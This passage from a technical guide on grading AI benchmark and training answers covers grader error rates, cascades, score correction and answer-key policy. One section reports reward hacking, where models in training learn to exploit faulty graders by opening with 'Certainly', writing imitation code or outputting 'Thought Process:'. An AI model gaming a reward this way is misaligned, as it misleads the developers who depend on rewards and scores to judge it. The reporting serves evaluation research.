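| Score (true score 6) | | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| False rejections | | 4 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| False acceptances | | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

Three of the strict grader's four false rejections are due to harmless extra words or a different order, and a test of knowledge doesn't need to reject those responses. The fourth response is harder to judge because it correctly names Twain but says he was born in Ohio instead of Missouri. If the test measures whether users can rely on everything a model tells them, this response is wrong and the true score is 5. In that case, the moderate grader makes no errors, and the lenient one accepts four of the five wrong responses.

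To set the strictness of grading, the evaluator first decides which answer forms belong in the acceptable set, and then how closely the grader has to follow it. The evaluator can count false rejections only after making the first decision.

### Partial and hedged answers

An evaluator may want to score "Estonia and Latvia", which names two of the three Baltic states, higher than "Barcelona". Partial credit for a list has to penalise wrong members as well as missing ones, or a model could get full marks by naming every country in Europe. One way to do this is to compute F1 over list members instead of words. "Estonia and Latvia" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 2/3, so it scores 0.80. Naming all three Baltic states plus Finland and Poland gives a precision of 3/5 and a recall of 1, which scores 0.75.

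Partial credit and all-or-nothing scoring can give very different results. *StudyBench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) scored models on 90 olympiad physics problems with 280 parts in total. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 answered 72.1% of the parts correctly but got every part right in only 40.0% of the problems. Partial credit is better for measuring how much physics the model can do, and all-or-nothing scoring is better for deciding whether to trust it with a whole problem.

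A hedged pair differs from an incomplete list because it gives two answers to a question that has only one. Full credit would reward hedging, but splitting the credit removes this incentive. If a model names $k$ candidates, assigns probability $q$ to one of them being right, and gets $1/k$ of a point when one is, its expected score is $q/k$. This is the average of the candidates' probabilities, so it can't exceed the probability of the best one. A model that assigns 80% to Twain and 20% to Harte has an expected score of 0.8 for answering "Mark Twain" and 0.5 for naming both. For most tests it is simpler to give hedged answers no credit, as SimpleQA does, and to say so in the prompt.

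### Strict and lenient scores side by side

An evaluator can also publish both a strict and a lenient score. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) did so in 2000 at the ninth Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), whose question-answering track asked systems to find answers in a large collection of documents and submit each answer with a document to support it. According to NIST's *TREC-9 Track Evaluation*, each question had one assessor, who judged all its answer-document pairs, 309 on average, as correct, incorrect or unsupported. If the question asked who wrote a novel, "Mark Twain" would be unsupported if it came with an article about steamboats that never mentions the novel. The strict score counted unsupported answers as wrong, and the lenient score counted them as right.

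The assessors required units and did not allow distracting information, but they accepted an answer that its document supported even if the document was wrong. The track therefore tested whether a system could find and read a source.

*FreshLLMs* (Vu, Iyyer and colleagues, 2023) describes a different pair of scores for FreshQA, a set of 600 questions, many of them about changing facts. In the relaxed mode, a response gets credit if its main answer is correct, even if it contains outdated or invented details that don't affect that answer. In the strict mode, any false claim makes the response wrong. If the correct answer is Mark Twain, "Mark Twain, who was born in Ohio" fails only in the strict mode. Both modes require a definite answer, so "Mark Twain or Bret Harte" fails in both.

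Reporting both a relaxed and a strict score shows how often a model gives the right main answer with something false beside it. If a model scores 80% in the relaxed mode and 65% in the strict mode, 15% of its responses do this. Evaluators need to publish the rule along with the label, because "strict" refers to evidence in TREC and to additional claims in FreshQA.

### When to be strict and when to be lenient

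The best argument for strict grading is that tasks often require precision. A nurse who asks for a dose needs the number and the unit, so "a few milligrams" is useless to her even if it is true. Strict grading also stops models from scoring higher by being vague. If a grader accepts "Spain" for "Madrid", a model that is likely to get the city wrong can raise its score by naming only the country.

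Strict rules are also easier to reproduce, if someone can write them down. NIST planned to require exact answers in 2000 but dropped the idea because it "could not come up with a reasonable definition of exact answer" (*TREC-9 Track Specifics*). Until 2002, systems in the TREC question answering track could return a snippet of text with the answer somewhere inside it. That year, the track began requiring answer strings with nothing more or less than the answer, according to Voorhees's *Overview of the TREC 2002 Question Answering Track*.

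The argument for leniency is that a test of knowledge should not measure phrasing. In the studies described earlier, strict graders lowered some models' scores by tens of points and others' by almost nothing, which is a serious problem for a ranking. Graders can fix this by being lenient about wording without being lenient about content. The moderate grader in the example accepts "In Madrid, near the Retiro park" but rejects "Spain".

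Strict grading is appropriate when another program will read the answer, when the question asks for a particular precision or form, or when acting on a wrong answer could hurt someone. Lenient grading is appropriate for comparing models with different writing styles and for testing dangerous knowledge. If a model correctly explains how to make a pathogen more infectious and an evaluator marks the answer wrong because of its wording, the evaluator will underestimate the risk.

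### Measuring the trade-off

*Hybrid Reinforcement*, which introduces a training method called HERO, measures this trade-off well by comparing graders on 750 responses to 250 mathematics problems whose answers are hard to check by rule. Three of the graders are rule-based, including two from verl, a software library for training models. Another is a reward model, a language model that scores each response for quality. The evaluator sets the strictness by choosing the threshold that turns this score into a verdict.

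| Grader | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Rules, verl's `math_reward` | 89.9% | 0.3% |
| Rules, Math-Verify library | 61.4% | 1.6% |
| Rules, verl's `math_verify` | 31.6% | 0.0% |
| Reward model, threshold 7 | 37.6% | 18.1% |
| Reward model, threshold 5 | 26.2% | 23.9% |
| Reward model, threshold 3 | 15.8% | 33.5% |
| Reward model, threshold 1 | 8.3% | 46.4% |

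Lowering the reward model's threshold makes it reject fewer correct answers but accept more wrong ones. A better grader can reduce both kinds of error. For example, verl's `math_verify` makes fewer of each than the reward model does at threshold 7. The reward model probably does worse partly because it scores a response without seeing the reference answer.

To choose between settings, an evaluator can put a cost on each error. If a share $a$ of responses is correct, a false rejection costs $c_r$ and a false acceptance costs $c_f$, the average cost per response is

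$$c_r\,r\,a + c_f\,f\,(1-a).$$

On 1,000 responses, half of them correct, the reward model would make 42 false rejections and 232 false acceptances at threshold 1, and 188 and 91 at threshold 7. The total errors are nearly the same, at 274 and 279. Threshold 7 is better if a false acceptance counts twice as much as a false rejection (a weighted total of 370 against 506), and threshold 1 is better if the weights are reversed (316 against 467).

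A threshold at which the two errors cancel for one model will give misleading scores for models with a different accuracy. At threshold 5, the reward model would give these responses a score of 48.9%, close to the true 50%, even though a quarter of its verdicts are wrong. With the same error rates, a model that is right 80% of the time would score 63.8%.

In the paper's hand-picked examples, some rule-based graders rejected correct answers, while a language model accepted an incomplete one. Math-Verify rejected the correct whole numbers −2 to 2 and 10 to 14 when a response put the two ranges in separate boxes. The stricter `math_reward` even rejected a boxed "f(x) = 2x" when the reference was f(x) = 2x. OpenAI's o3 accepted both answers, but it also accepted an incomplete set of triples that Math-Verify, `math_reward` and verl's `math_verify` all rejected. verl's `math_verify` gave the right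 verdict on every example.

### Rules first, then a model

Rules rarely accept wrong answers, and models recognise unusual wordings, so many evaluators combine them in a cascade. They apply the rules to every response first, then use a model to recheck only the responses that the rules reject.

Let $r_1$ and $f_1$ be the error rates of the rules, and let $r_2$ and $f_2$ be those of the matcher on the responses that the rules reject. The cascade rejects a correct answer only if both stages do, but it accepts a wrong one if either stage does:

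$$r = r_1 r_2, \qquad f = f_1 + (1-f_1)f_2.$$

With the rule-based grader from the earlier example ($r_1$ = 14%, $f_1$ = 1%) and a matcher with $r_2$ = 10% and $f_2$ = 5%, the cascade has a false rejection rate of 1.4% and a false acceptance rate of about 6%. For a model that is right 80% of the time, the score rises from 69.0% with the rules alone to 80.1% with the cascade. For a model that is right 10% of the time, it rises from 9.5% to 15.2%, so the rules alone are more accurate. A cascade helps most when the models are good and the rules reject many of their correct answers.

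Chen and colleagues use a cascade for StudyBench. Rules first grade nine types of answer differently, including numbers, equations, intervals and short phrases, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash then reviews the answers the rules reject. They checked the agreement between the two stages on 6,720 judgements of Qwen3-8B's responses to the olympiad problems.

| | Judgements | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the rules | 739 | 11.0% |
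| Rejected by the rules, accepted by the model | 1,753 | 26.1% |
| Rejected by both | 4,228 | 62.9% |

The model more than tripled the number of accepted answers. Many of the answers it recovered were rearranged equations, intervals written as inequalities, or constants written with a different symbol, such as $k$ for $k_B$. The two stages almost always agreed on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions.

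From these counts, Chen and colleagues calculate that the rules found only 29.65% of the correct answers. This assumes that the model's verdicts are right and that it would have accepted the 739 answers it was never given. The first assumption matters more, because matchers often lean towards accepting answers and most of the responses the model reviewed were wrong. If the model accepted 10% of the wrong answers it reviewed and rejected no correct ones, about 470 of the 1,753 recovered answers would be wrong, and the true accuracy would be 30.1% instead of 37.1%. A person could check for such errors by reading a sample of the recovered answers.

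In a cascade, the second grader reviews only the answers that the rules reject, so the rules have to be strict enough not to accept wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi mention a cascade that accepts any answer that is off by one if the reference is 10,000 or larger, probably because of a relative tolerance. If false acceptances are worse than false rejections, the evaluator can have the second grader review the accepted answers instead.

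### When the grade is a training reward

Developers also use graders to train models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several responses to a question and the grader gives each a reward of 1 or 0. Training then makes responses with above-average rewards more likely. If every response gets the same reward, the model learns nothing from that question.

A correct response earns an average reward of $1-r$ and a wrong one earns $f$. The difference is

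$$J = 1 - r - f,$$

the same factor by which grading errors shrink the gap between two models' scores. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what $J$ implies for training if errors are random. Let $p$ be the probability that the model answers a question wrongly. In their simplest case it changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except $J$ is positive, so $J$ sets the direction. Above zero, wrong answers become rarer and noise only slows the learning. At zero, the model drifts. Below zero, wrong answers take over. When Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python code with artificial grading errors, accuracy rose or fell as the theory predicts.

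Even when errors are random, a model's final accuracy depends on which type of error is more common, as well as on $J$. Gupta and Joshi report that, at a $J$ of 0.3, Rad and colleagues' model reached 16.0% accuracy when most errors were false rejections and 14.6% when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8% without errors. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* found instead that false rejections lowered accuracy faster for two small Qwen2.5 models on grade-school mathematics. So it is unclear which type of random error is worse.

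False rejections are common in training data. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, had a 7-billion-parameter model write four responses to each of more than 250,000 mathematics problems. They graded the responses with Prime Verifier, a widely used rule-based grader, and then asked two language models to review about 226,000 that it had rejected. Both models judged 87,000 of them (38.5%) correct. Xu and colleagues read 200 of these and agreed with the models on 199. The most common cause of false rejection was ordinary language in the response or the reference answer.

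The 38.5% is a share of the rejected responses, although the paper's abstract describes it as a share of all responses. The false rejection rate, meaning the share of correct responses that were rejected, is roughly 10% if the rules correctly accepted nearly all of the other 770,000 or so responses. The true figure may be somewhat higher, since a rejected answer counted as correct only if both models marked it correct.

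These errors waste training questions. Early in one training run, Prime Verifier rejected every response to 50% of the questions, while the language models rejected every response to only 35%. On the 15% that make up the difference, the model being trained had found a right answer but got no reward for it. Xu and colleagues therefore trained TinyV, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, to review the rules' rejections during training. With TinyV added, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on four tests was 54.5%, compared with 51.8% with the rules alone, and training took about 6% longer. Most of the gain came from one test whose answers are hard to check by rule, and accuracy fell slightly on one of the other three. Xu and colleagues had also chosen training questions known to cause false rejections, so the gain on ordinary data may be smaller.

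### False acceptances that a model can learn to produce

Real grading errors are rarely random, and a model in training can learn what triggers them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this on sums of decimal numbers, for which a program can always compute the right answer. They added one deliberate fault at a time to a perfect grader and trained two models with it.

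Systematic false rejections mostly caused delays. One faulty grader rejected every answer written in English, so at first it rejected almost everything. Qwen3-1.7B learned to answer in Chinese, and its accuracy then rose as usual. The other model, OLMo3-7B, learned to fool the language detector.

False acceptances did lasting damage. When the grader accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", the model began its responses with that word and its accuracy stopped improving at 64.3%, according to Gupta and Joshi. When the accepted word was "python", the model learned to write imitation code followed by an arbitrary number, and its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under the perfect grader.

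This is because training changes the error rates. If a grader rejects one form of a correct answer, the model can get more reward by using another form, so $r$ falls and $J$ rises. If a grader accepts wrong answers that contain some feature, the model can get more reward by producing that feature, so $f$ rises towards 1 and $J$ falls towards zero. Soon every response gets a reward, right or wrong, and the model can't learn anything more from the rewards. If the feature goes with worse answers, as "python" did, accuracy collapses because the model abandons its correct methods before the rewards become equal.

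A grader with a low error rate at the start of training can still lead to poor final accuracy. Egashira and colleagues compared a grader that accepted answers within a tolerance on both sides of the right number with one that accepted them on one side only. The one-sided grader accepted fewer wrong answers at first but led to worse final accuracy, apparently because it taught the models to aim too high or too low. False rejections can also do lasting harm if the model can't avoid them. A grader that rejects every answer in one subject gives the model no training signal for improving in that subject.

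These faults were artificial, but models exploit real graders too. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a language model grader tended to accept responses that opened like reasoning, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". *Hybrid Reinforcement* reports that training with the reward model alone on hard-to-check problems raised the average reward from below 5 to above 40 in about 150 steps, while accuracy on MATH-500 fell from about 75% at step 50 to almost zero.

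Using a correct grader for only some training steps still helps. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, using one at every tenth step turned most plateaus into delays, but preventing a collapse required using it at every second step. Most subjects have no such grader, so a developer has to weigh the correct answers that a grading model would recover against the wrong ones that the model being trained might learn to produce. Xu and colleagues used a grading model, TinyV, in the training loop, but they did not report how often it accepts wrong answers. Chen and colleagues use their full cascade to score StudyBench but only the rules as a training reward, even though the rules miss most of the correct answers.

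## Testing the grader and correcting scores for its errors

A carefully designed grader can still contain bugs, and the scores don't reveal them. An evaluator can find many of these bugs before scoring by testing the grader on answers whose correct verdict is known: the reference answers, equivalent rewrites of them, and near misses. People then label a sample of real responses by hand, and the evaluator uses those labels to estimate the grader's error rates and correct the scores.

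| Test input | Who wrote *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*? | What is 2/4 as a number? | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference answer | Samuel Langhorne Clemens | 1/2 | accept |
| Equivalent rewrite | Mark Twain; Clemens, Samuel Langhorne | 0.5; "1/2" with a full stop | accept |
| Near miss | Samuel Twain; not Mark Twain; Mark Twain or Bret Harte | −1/2; 1/3; 1/2 or 1/3 | reject |
| No answer | An empty line; a colon | An empty line; a colon | reject |

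A program can rerun all of these tests in minutes whenever someone changes the grader or the key.

### Reference answers and equivalent rewrites

The simplest test is to write each reference answer in the format the prompt requests and run it through the whole grader, including extraction. If the grader rejects any reference answer, it has a bug. According to *Where the Verifier Fails*, Hugging Face has reported that one evaluation program accepted only about 94% of its own reference answers.

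In *Scientific Agents*, Kassis (2026) wrote 313 test cases for a rule-based grader of 60 problems from BioMysteryBench, a benchmark in which an AI agent analyses an unlabelled biological dataset. The cases covered every key and exposed two bugs. One key required "sample" to be followed directly by a number, but the grader's normalisation put an underscore between them. The key for the answer "LINE" also accepted "LINE-2".

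A reference answer can pass this test and still be faulty. In ClimaQA, a set of climate questions that Kassis also used, some reference answers ended in a stray comma, such as "evaporation,". The grader would have accepted "evaporation," but it rejected "evaporation". Removing the comma before comparison gave credit to 32 more responses across seven questions. The evaluator also has to test rewrites of each reference answer to catch such faults.

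*Where the Verifier Fails*, an audit from September 2026, used this method on four graders of mathematics. It started with 4,990 reference answers, 2,990 from existing datasets and 2,000 written for the audit, and applied 43 rewriting rules. Some rules preserve an answer's meaning, such as adding a full stop or turning 1/3 into 12/36, while others change it, such as adding 1 to a number. The audit collected 307,420 verdicts.

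Two of the graders used the Math-Verify library, one set to look for LaTeX (the default) and the other set to look only for plain expressions. The third was a text normaliser from the DeepSeek-Math project. The fourth was a cascade that compares the text, then the numbers with a relative tolerance of 0.01%, and then the expressions with SymPy.

| Grader | Equivalent pairs scored | Accepted | No verdict | Accepted out of all 31,266 pairs |
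|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math normaliser | 28,570 | 95.2% | 0% | 87% |
| Cascade | 31,266 | 87.3% | 12.7% | 87% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX | 31,266 | 79.9% | 0% | 80% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 22,953 | 53.8% | 0% | 42% |

The published range, from 53.8% to 95.2%, excludes the kinds of rewrite outside each grader's stated scope. That is fair to the programmers, but an evaluator choosing a grader needs to know how it handles every answer. The last column, calculated from the audit's counts, therefore includes all the pairs. The normaliser no longer ranks first there because it rejects every reordered set and every unreduced fraction. The two Math-Verify settings gave different verdicts on 49.9% of the pairs, so identifying a grader requires its settings as well as the library's name.

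The cascade accepted every equivalent pair on which it reached a verdict. Its failures were all crashes or timeouts, and it never returned a verdict on a set or an unreduced fraction. The audit counts crashes and timeouts separately from rejections because, if a crash counted as a rejection, a grader that crashed on every wrong answer would appear to have a false acceptance rate of zero.

Whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures of Math-Verify's default setting and 74.1% of those of the plain setting. Both settings accepted one half written in LaTeX but rejected the same fraction followed by a full stop. Such faults are much easier to fix than errors in reading mathematics. But about half of the test pairs involved whitespace or punctuation, which inflates their share of the failures. The default setting rejected 37.2% of the whitespace and punctuation rewrites and 37.5% of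 the rewritten sets, so sets would matter just as much on a benchmark where many answers are sets.

Results also depend on the choice of reference answers. Without the 2,000 written for the audit, acceptance ranges from 57.5% to 88.3%, and the cascade moves slightly ahead of the normaliser.

The audit's rewrites show which answer forms a grader mishandles, but none of these figures is the share of points a model would lose. That share depends on how often those forms occur in real responses, which differs from their rate in the audit and can only be measured from real responses. For example, a model that never puts a full stop after its answer loses no points to that bug.

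### Near misses that the grader must refuse

A grader that accepts every answer would pass all the tests so far, so the evaluator also needs to test it on wrong answers that resemble right ones, starting with the forms that the answer key lists as unacceptable.

Near misses for numeric answers have to cover the whole range of sizes in the benchmark. When the audit added 1 to the reference answer, three of the graders rejected every result. The cascade rejected all 1,081 results where the reference was below 10,000 but accepted all 206 where it was 10,000 or more, so a test using only small numbers would have missed the fault. The cascade accepted the larger numbers because it has a relative tolerance of 0.01%, which is exactly the difference between 10,000 and 10,001. Its overall false acceptance rate on this test was 16.0%, which doesn't show that the errors depended on the size of the number.

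Kassis tested the BioMysteryBench grader on 32 invented wrong text answers, including negations ("not" followed by the right label), hedges (the right label joined to another by "or"), extra items in a list and numbers outside the accepted range. The ordinary rules rejected only 16. Many of the rules look for the right term anywhere in the answer, so they accept it even after "not".

Kassis then added three stricter rules, which reject answers that contain a negation, offer alternatives, or run longer than 15 words. Together they rejected 31 of the 32. Both versions accepted 16 of 17 correct answers and rejected the other because the numeric rule reads only the first number it finds.

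The stricter rules did not change the score of any real response, so hedging had not inflated the published results. But all the responses came from one model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. A model that hedges more could score higher under the ordinary rules, and a model in training could learn to hedge for that reason.

If the grader is a language model, the near misses used to test it should include responses with no content. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which Llama-3-70B accepted single symbols and stock openings such as "Thought Process:" as correct 80.6% of the time on average, and GPT-4o did so 14.6% of the time.

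*Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) describes software that generates tests for such graders from existing responses. It rewrites a response so that the label should change but the topic and structure stay the same, then checks that the grader's verdict changes too. In other tests, it changes only the layout or wording and checks that the verdict stays the same. Unlike applying a mathematical rule, paraphrasing can accidentally alter the meaning, so the software includes a step to validate the new responses. An evaluator should still read the cases that the grader fails, since faulty tests will cause some of the failures.

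### Labelling real responses

Invented answers cannot show how a particular model tends to answer. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore tells evaluators to check automatic scores against human judgements on a representative sample. To estimate the grader's error rates, the evaluator should draw responses at random from each model, regardless of how the grader scored them.

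People tend to check the difficult cases, which helps find bugs but gives misleading rates. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, Crayton (2026) studied a grader that decides whether a chatbot has made unsupported claims about a film, city or scientist that does not exist. With the same instructions, the same grader agreed with the reference labels on 80.0% of a sample weighted towards difficult cases and 92.4% of a balanced sample.

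The labellers should decide whether each answer is correct, not whether it matches the key. Otherwise they will make the same mistakes as the grader when the key is wrong, and the wrong key will go unnoticed. The labellers should not see the grader's verdict or the model's name. Two people should label at least part of the sample independently, because labels that are wrong 3% of the time are not accurate enough to measure a 1% error rate.

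The rates also need rechecking when the grader scores a stronger model. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a judge with no reference answer rejected 68% of the wrong answers from weaker models but only 17% of those from stronger ones. The judge also rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter.

### How many labels are enough

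Suppose the false rejection rate is about $r$, and the evaluator wants to estimate it to within $d$ with 95% confidence. The number of correct answers needed is roughly

$$m = \frac{1.96^2\, r(1-r)}{d^2}.$$

For a rate of 5% and a margin of 2 points, this is $3.84 \times 0.0475 / 0.0004$, or about 456.

| Expected false rejection rate | Correct answers needed, within 2 points | Within 5 points |
|---|---|---|
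| 5% | 456 | 73 |
| 10% | 864 | 138 |
| 15% | 1,225 | 196 |

These sample sizes are numbers of correct answers, which the evaluator can identify only by labelling responses. If a model is right 80% of the time, the evaluator has to label about 570 random responses to find 456 correct ones. Estimating a 5% false acceptance rate just as precisely takes 456 wrong answers, and therefore about 2,280 random responses from the same model. Labelling only answers that the grader rejected would find wrong ones faster but miss the wrong answers it accepted, which are the ones to count.

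A grader that accepts none of the 60 wrong answers in a test sample could still have a false acceptance rate as high as 5%.

The formula also assumes that the errors are independent, but errors on several responses to the same question usually are not. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between grading failures on eight responses to the same question. At that correlation, eight responses give about as much information as $8/(1 + 7 \times 0.53) = 1.7$ independent ones. It is much better to label one response to each of many questions.

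### The corrected score

With both error rates in hand, the evaluator can work back from the observed score to the true accuracy. The formula for the observed score was $S = a(1-r) + (1-a)f$. Collecting the terms that contain the true accuracy $a$ gives

$$S = f + a(1-r-f),$$

and therefore

$$a = \frac{S-f}{1-r-f}.$$

If the observed score is 0.68, the false acceptance rate is 0.02 and the false rejection rate is 0.15, then

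$$a = \frac{0.68-0.02}{1-0.15-0.02} = \frac{0.66}{0.83} \approx 0.795.$$

We can check this on 1,000 questions. The model answers 795 correctly and 205 wrongly. The grader accepts 85% of the correct answers, which is 676, and 2% of the wrong ones, which is 4. The total is 680 accepted answers, which matches the observed score.

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls it the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after the two researchers who published it in 1978. A result below 0 or above 1 can come from chance, but it may also mean the error rates do not apply to the responses being scored.

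*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction in a study of scientific peer reviews, where GPT-5.4 classified 65,704 pairs as similar or not. On 164 labelled pairs, GPT-5.4 recognised 61 of the 70 similar ones and 91 of the 94 others, which gives $r$ = 12.9% and $f$ = 3.2%. With these rates, the correction would raise a raw share of 50% to about 56% but would hardly change one of 20%, because the two kinds of error would cancel. The correction assumes that the rates stay constant over all 65,704 pairs, which the paper acknowledges as a limitation.

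### Uncertainty in the corrected score

The corrected score is less certain than the observed one, because the error rates are themselves estimates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that allows for this. If the test has $n$ questions and people have labelled $m_1$ correct and $m_0$ wrong answers, the standard error is approximately

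$$\frac{1}{1-r-f}\sqrt{\frac{S(1-S)}{n} + \frac{a^2\,r(1-r)}{m_1} + \frac{(1-a)^2 f(1-f)}{m_0}}.$$

The three terms under the root come from the limited number of questions, the estimate of $r$ and the estimate of $f$. Dividing by $1-r-f$ makes all of them larger, and a poor grader makes them much larger. (The full version adds one success and one failure to each estimated rate, so that a rate of zero does not count as certain.)

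Suppose the test has 1,000 questions and people label 300 other responses from the same model, of which about 239 are correct and 61 wrong. The observed score is 68.0%, with a margin of 2.9 points at 95% confidence. This narrow interval lies well below the true accuracy. The corrected score is 79.5%. Its margin would be 3.5 points if the grader's error rates were known exactly, but it is 5.6 points once their uncertainty is included.

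The evaluator could also ignore the grader and use only the 300 human labels. The margin would then be 4.6 points, smaller than the corrected score's margin, even though the correction uses 1,000 more responses. Lee and colleagues calculated that if the two error rates are equal, the correction can beat human labels alone only when both are below about 15%, even with unlimited questions. For a model that is right 80% of the time, both must be below about 11%. None of the seven language models that Lee and colleagues tested as judges was accurate enough on a benchmark of human preferences between chatbots, but GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

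A method called PPI++, short for prediction-powered inference, makes better use of the same labels. Let $h$ be the model's accuracy on the labelled responses according to people, and let $S_L$ be the grader's score on those same responses. The estimate is

$$h + \lambda(S - S_L).$$

If the grader gives the labelled responses 66% and the rest of the test 68%, the labelled sample was probably a little harder, so the method raises the score from human labels by a fraction $\lambda$ of the difference. It chooses the $\lambda$ that makes the estimate most precise, here about 0.48. If the grader is useless, $\lambda$ is near zero and the estimate depends almost entirely on the human labels.

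| Method, with 300 labelled responses and 1,000 others | Margin at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| Corrected score | 5.6 points |
| Human labels only | 4.6 points |
| PPI++ | 3.5 points |

PPI++ is therefore a better choice than the corrected score when people have labelled a random sample of the same model's responses to the same test. The corrected score has an advantage when the labelled sample is easier or harder than the test. Lee and colleagues show that it stays accurate if the grader's two error rates are the same on both, while simpler forms of prediction-powered inference become biased.

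### Why each model needs its own error rates

Measuring the grader's error rates once and using them for every model requires fewer labels, but it cannot correct a ranking. For any useful grader, the correction divides the gap between two scores by the same $1-r-f$, which widens the gap without changing the order.

Models A and B from the earlier example are right 80% and 72% of the time but score 68.0% and 70.6%. Correcting each score with that model's own false rejection rate restores the true figures. Correcting both with the average rate of 8.5% gives 74.3% and 77.1%, which widens the lead of B, the worse model, from 2.6 points to 2.8.

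*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found the same effect in real data. It compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on two MMLU-Pro subjects, using language models as judges. The table gives Gemma's lead in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals, when Mistral Large was the judge.

| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
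| Observed scores | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Corrected with shared rates | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Corrected with each model's rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++ with each model's labels | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

In biology, correcting with shared error rates turned a real lead of about 5 points into an apparent deficit of 33. Using separate rates for each model removed the false confidence but made the interval too wide to be useful, because the judge was too inaccurate. Its $1-r-f$ was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's, and dividing by 0.09 multiplies every error by about 11. Even PPI++ gave an interval that misses the true difference, so replacing the judge would help more than further statistical correction.

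In mathematics, correcting both models' scores with the same judge error rates showed a clear lead for Qwen when the models were practically tied, even though the judge's quality did not differ significantly between the two models. A non-significant difference does not justify sharing the rates, because a small sample can easily miss a difference in error rates that is large enough to matter.

The same problem arises when one model answers under two different prompts. In Crayton's balanced sample, the grader agreed with the reference labels on 92.4% of responses. But its false acceptance rate, which here means how often it reported an unsupported claim where there was none, ranged from 2.6% under one prompt to 33.3% under another. Each prompt had only 48 responses, so chance could explain much of that range.

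Crayton's more convincing test used 300 matched cases, each with one model's responses to one question under different prompts. A prompt expressing confidence in the model's knowledge raised the rate of unsupported claims by 9.3 points over a neutral prompt, according to the grader. The increase was 2.3 points according to the reference labels, which could be chance. Another language model produced the reference labels, so they may also contain errors. But the comparison shows why it helps to label both models' responses to the same questions, since the labels then measure the difference directly.

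Correcting the scores would have been a poor substitute. For another pair of prompts, the labels on the matched cases gave a difference of 7.0 points (interval 2.1 to 11.8), while the correction based on 48 responses per prompt gave 3.2 points (interval −14.6 to 19.7).

### What to publish about a grader

Most papers name the benchmark and give a score, which is too little for a reader to judge the grader. The recommendations in this recent work largely agree, and an evaluator can follow them with a page of documentation and a data file:

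- **The exact grader.** For a program, this means the version, extraction settings, tolerances, time limit and supporting software. For a language model, it means the version, provider, full prompt and sampling settings. *Where the Verifier Fails* even fixes the version of the parser underneath Math-Verify, because different versions behave differently.
- **The answer key,** with a version number, including the forms to refuse.
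- **The test results,** with separate counts for reference answers, rewrites and near misses, and with crashes counted apart from rejections.
- **The labelled sample for each model.** Readers need the number of correct answers accepted and rejected, the number of wrong answers accepted and rejected, how the evaluator chose the responses, who labelled them and how often the labellers agreed.
- **Both scores.** The observed score should appear beside the corrected one, with the method of correction and an interval for each. Fiedler asks evaluators to state which sources of uncertainty the interval includes, because one that covers only the choice of questions will be too narrow.
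- **The difference between models,** with its own interval, whenever the report claims that one model is better.

Crayton adds that evaluators should decide before seeing the results how much grading error to accept in a comparison. Otherwise they can easily accept a 3-point error when it favours the expected winner. If the grader is poor, Fiedler advises weakening the claim rather than looking for the correction that gives the most pleasing number.

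The International Network also asks evaluators to keep complete logs of the responses and the grader's output. If the questions don't need to stay secret, publishing these logs lets others regrade the same responses without paying to run the models again. Kassis reports results from both the original and the repaired BioMysteryBench grader, and the two sets of results differ by 0.6 points on the main comparison. Kassis has not released the evaluation logs, however, and acknowledges that this limits outside checks.

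## Changing the answer key after scoring has begun

Tests of the answer key catch only the faults someone thought to test for, so real responses will contain some correct answers that the key lacks. By the time these turn up, the people deciding whether to add them may know which model the change would help.

An evaluator should finalize the answer key before scoring because many rulings on borderline answers could reasonably go either way, such as whether to accept "Rufus" for "Rufus and Chaka Khan". Suppose two models each give 20 such answers on a test of 1,000 questions. An evaluator who accepts them from one model and rejects them from the other gives the first a 2-percentage-point advantage, and could defend each ruling. If the key is already written, nobody can widen it for a favoured model, even by accident.

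But keeping a faulty key doesn't make a test fair. *Terminal-style Mathematical Modeling Bench* (2026) took one wrong reference value from a published paper. Before the key was corrected, twelve models that gave the correct value scored 49.82%, while two that matched the paper's error scored 100%. When experts regraded three sets of physics problems for *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), they found the benchmark or its grader at fault in 148 of the 152 cases they audited, and the model at fault in the other four.

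### Reviewing only one model's failures

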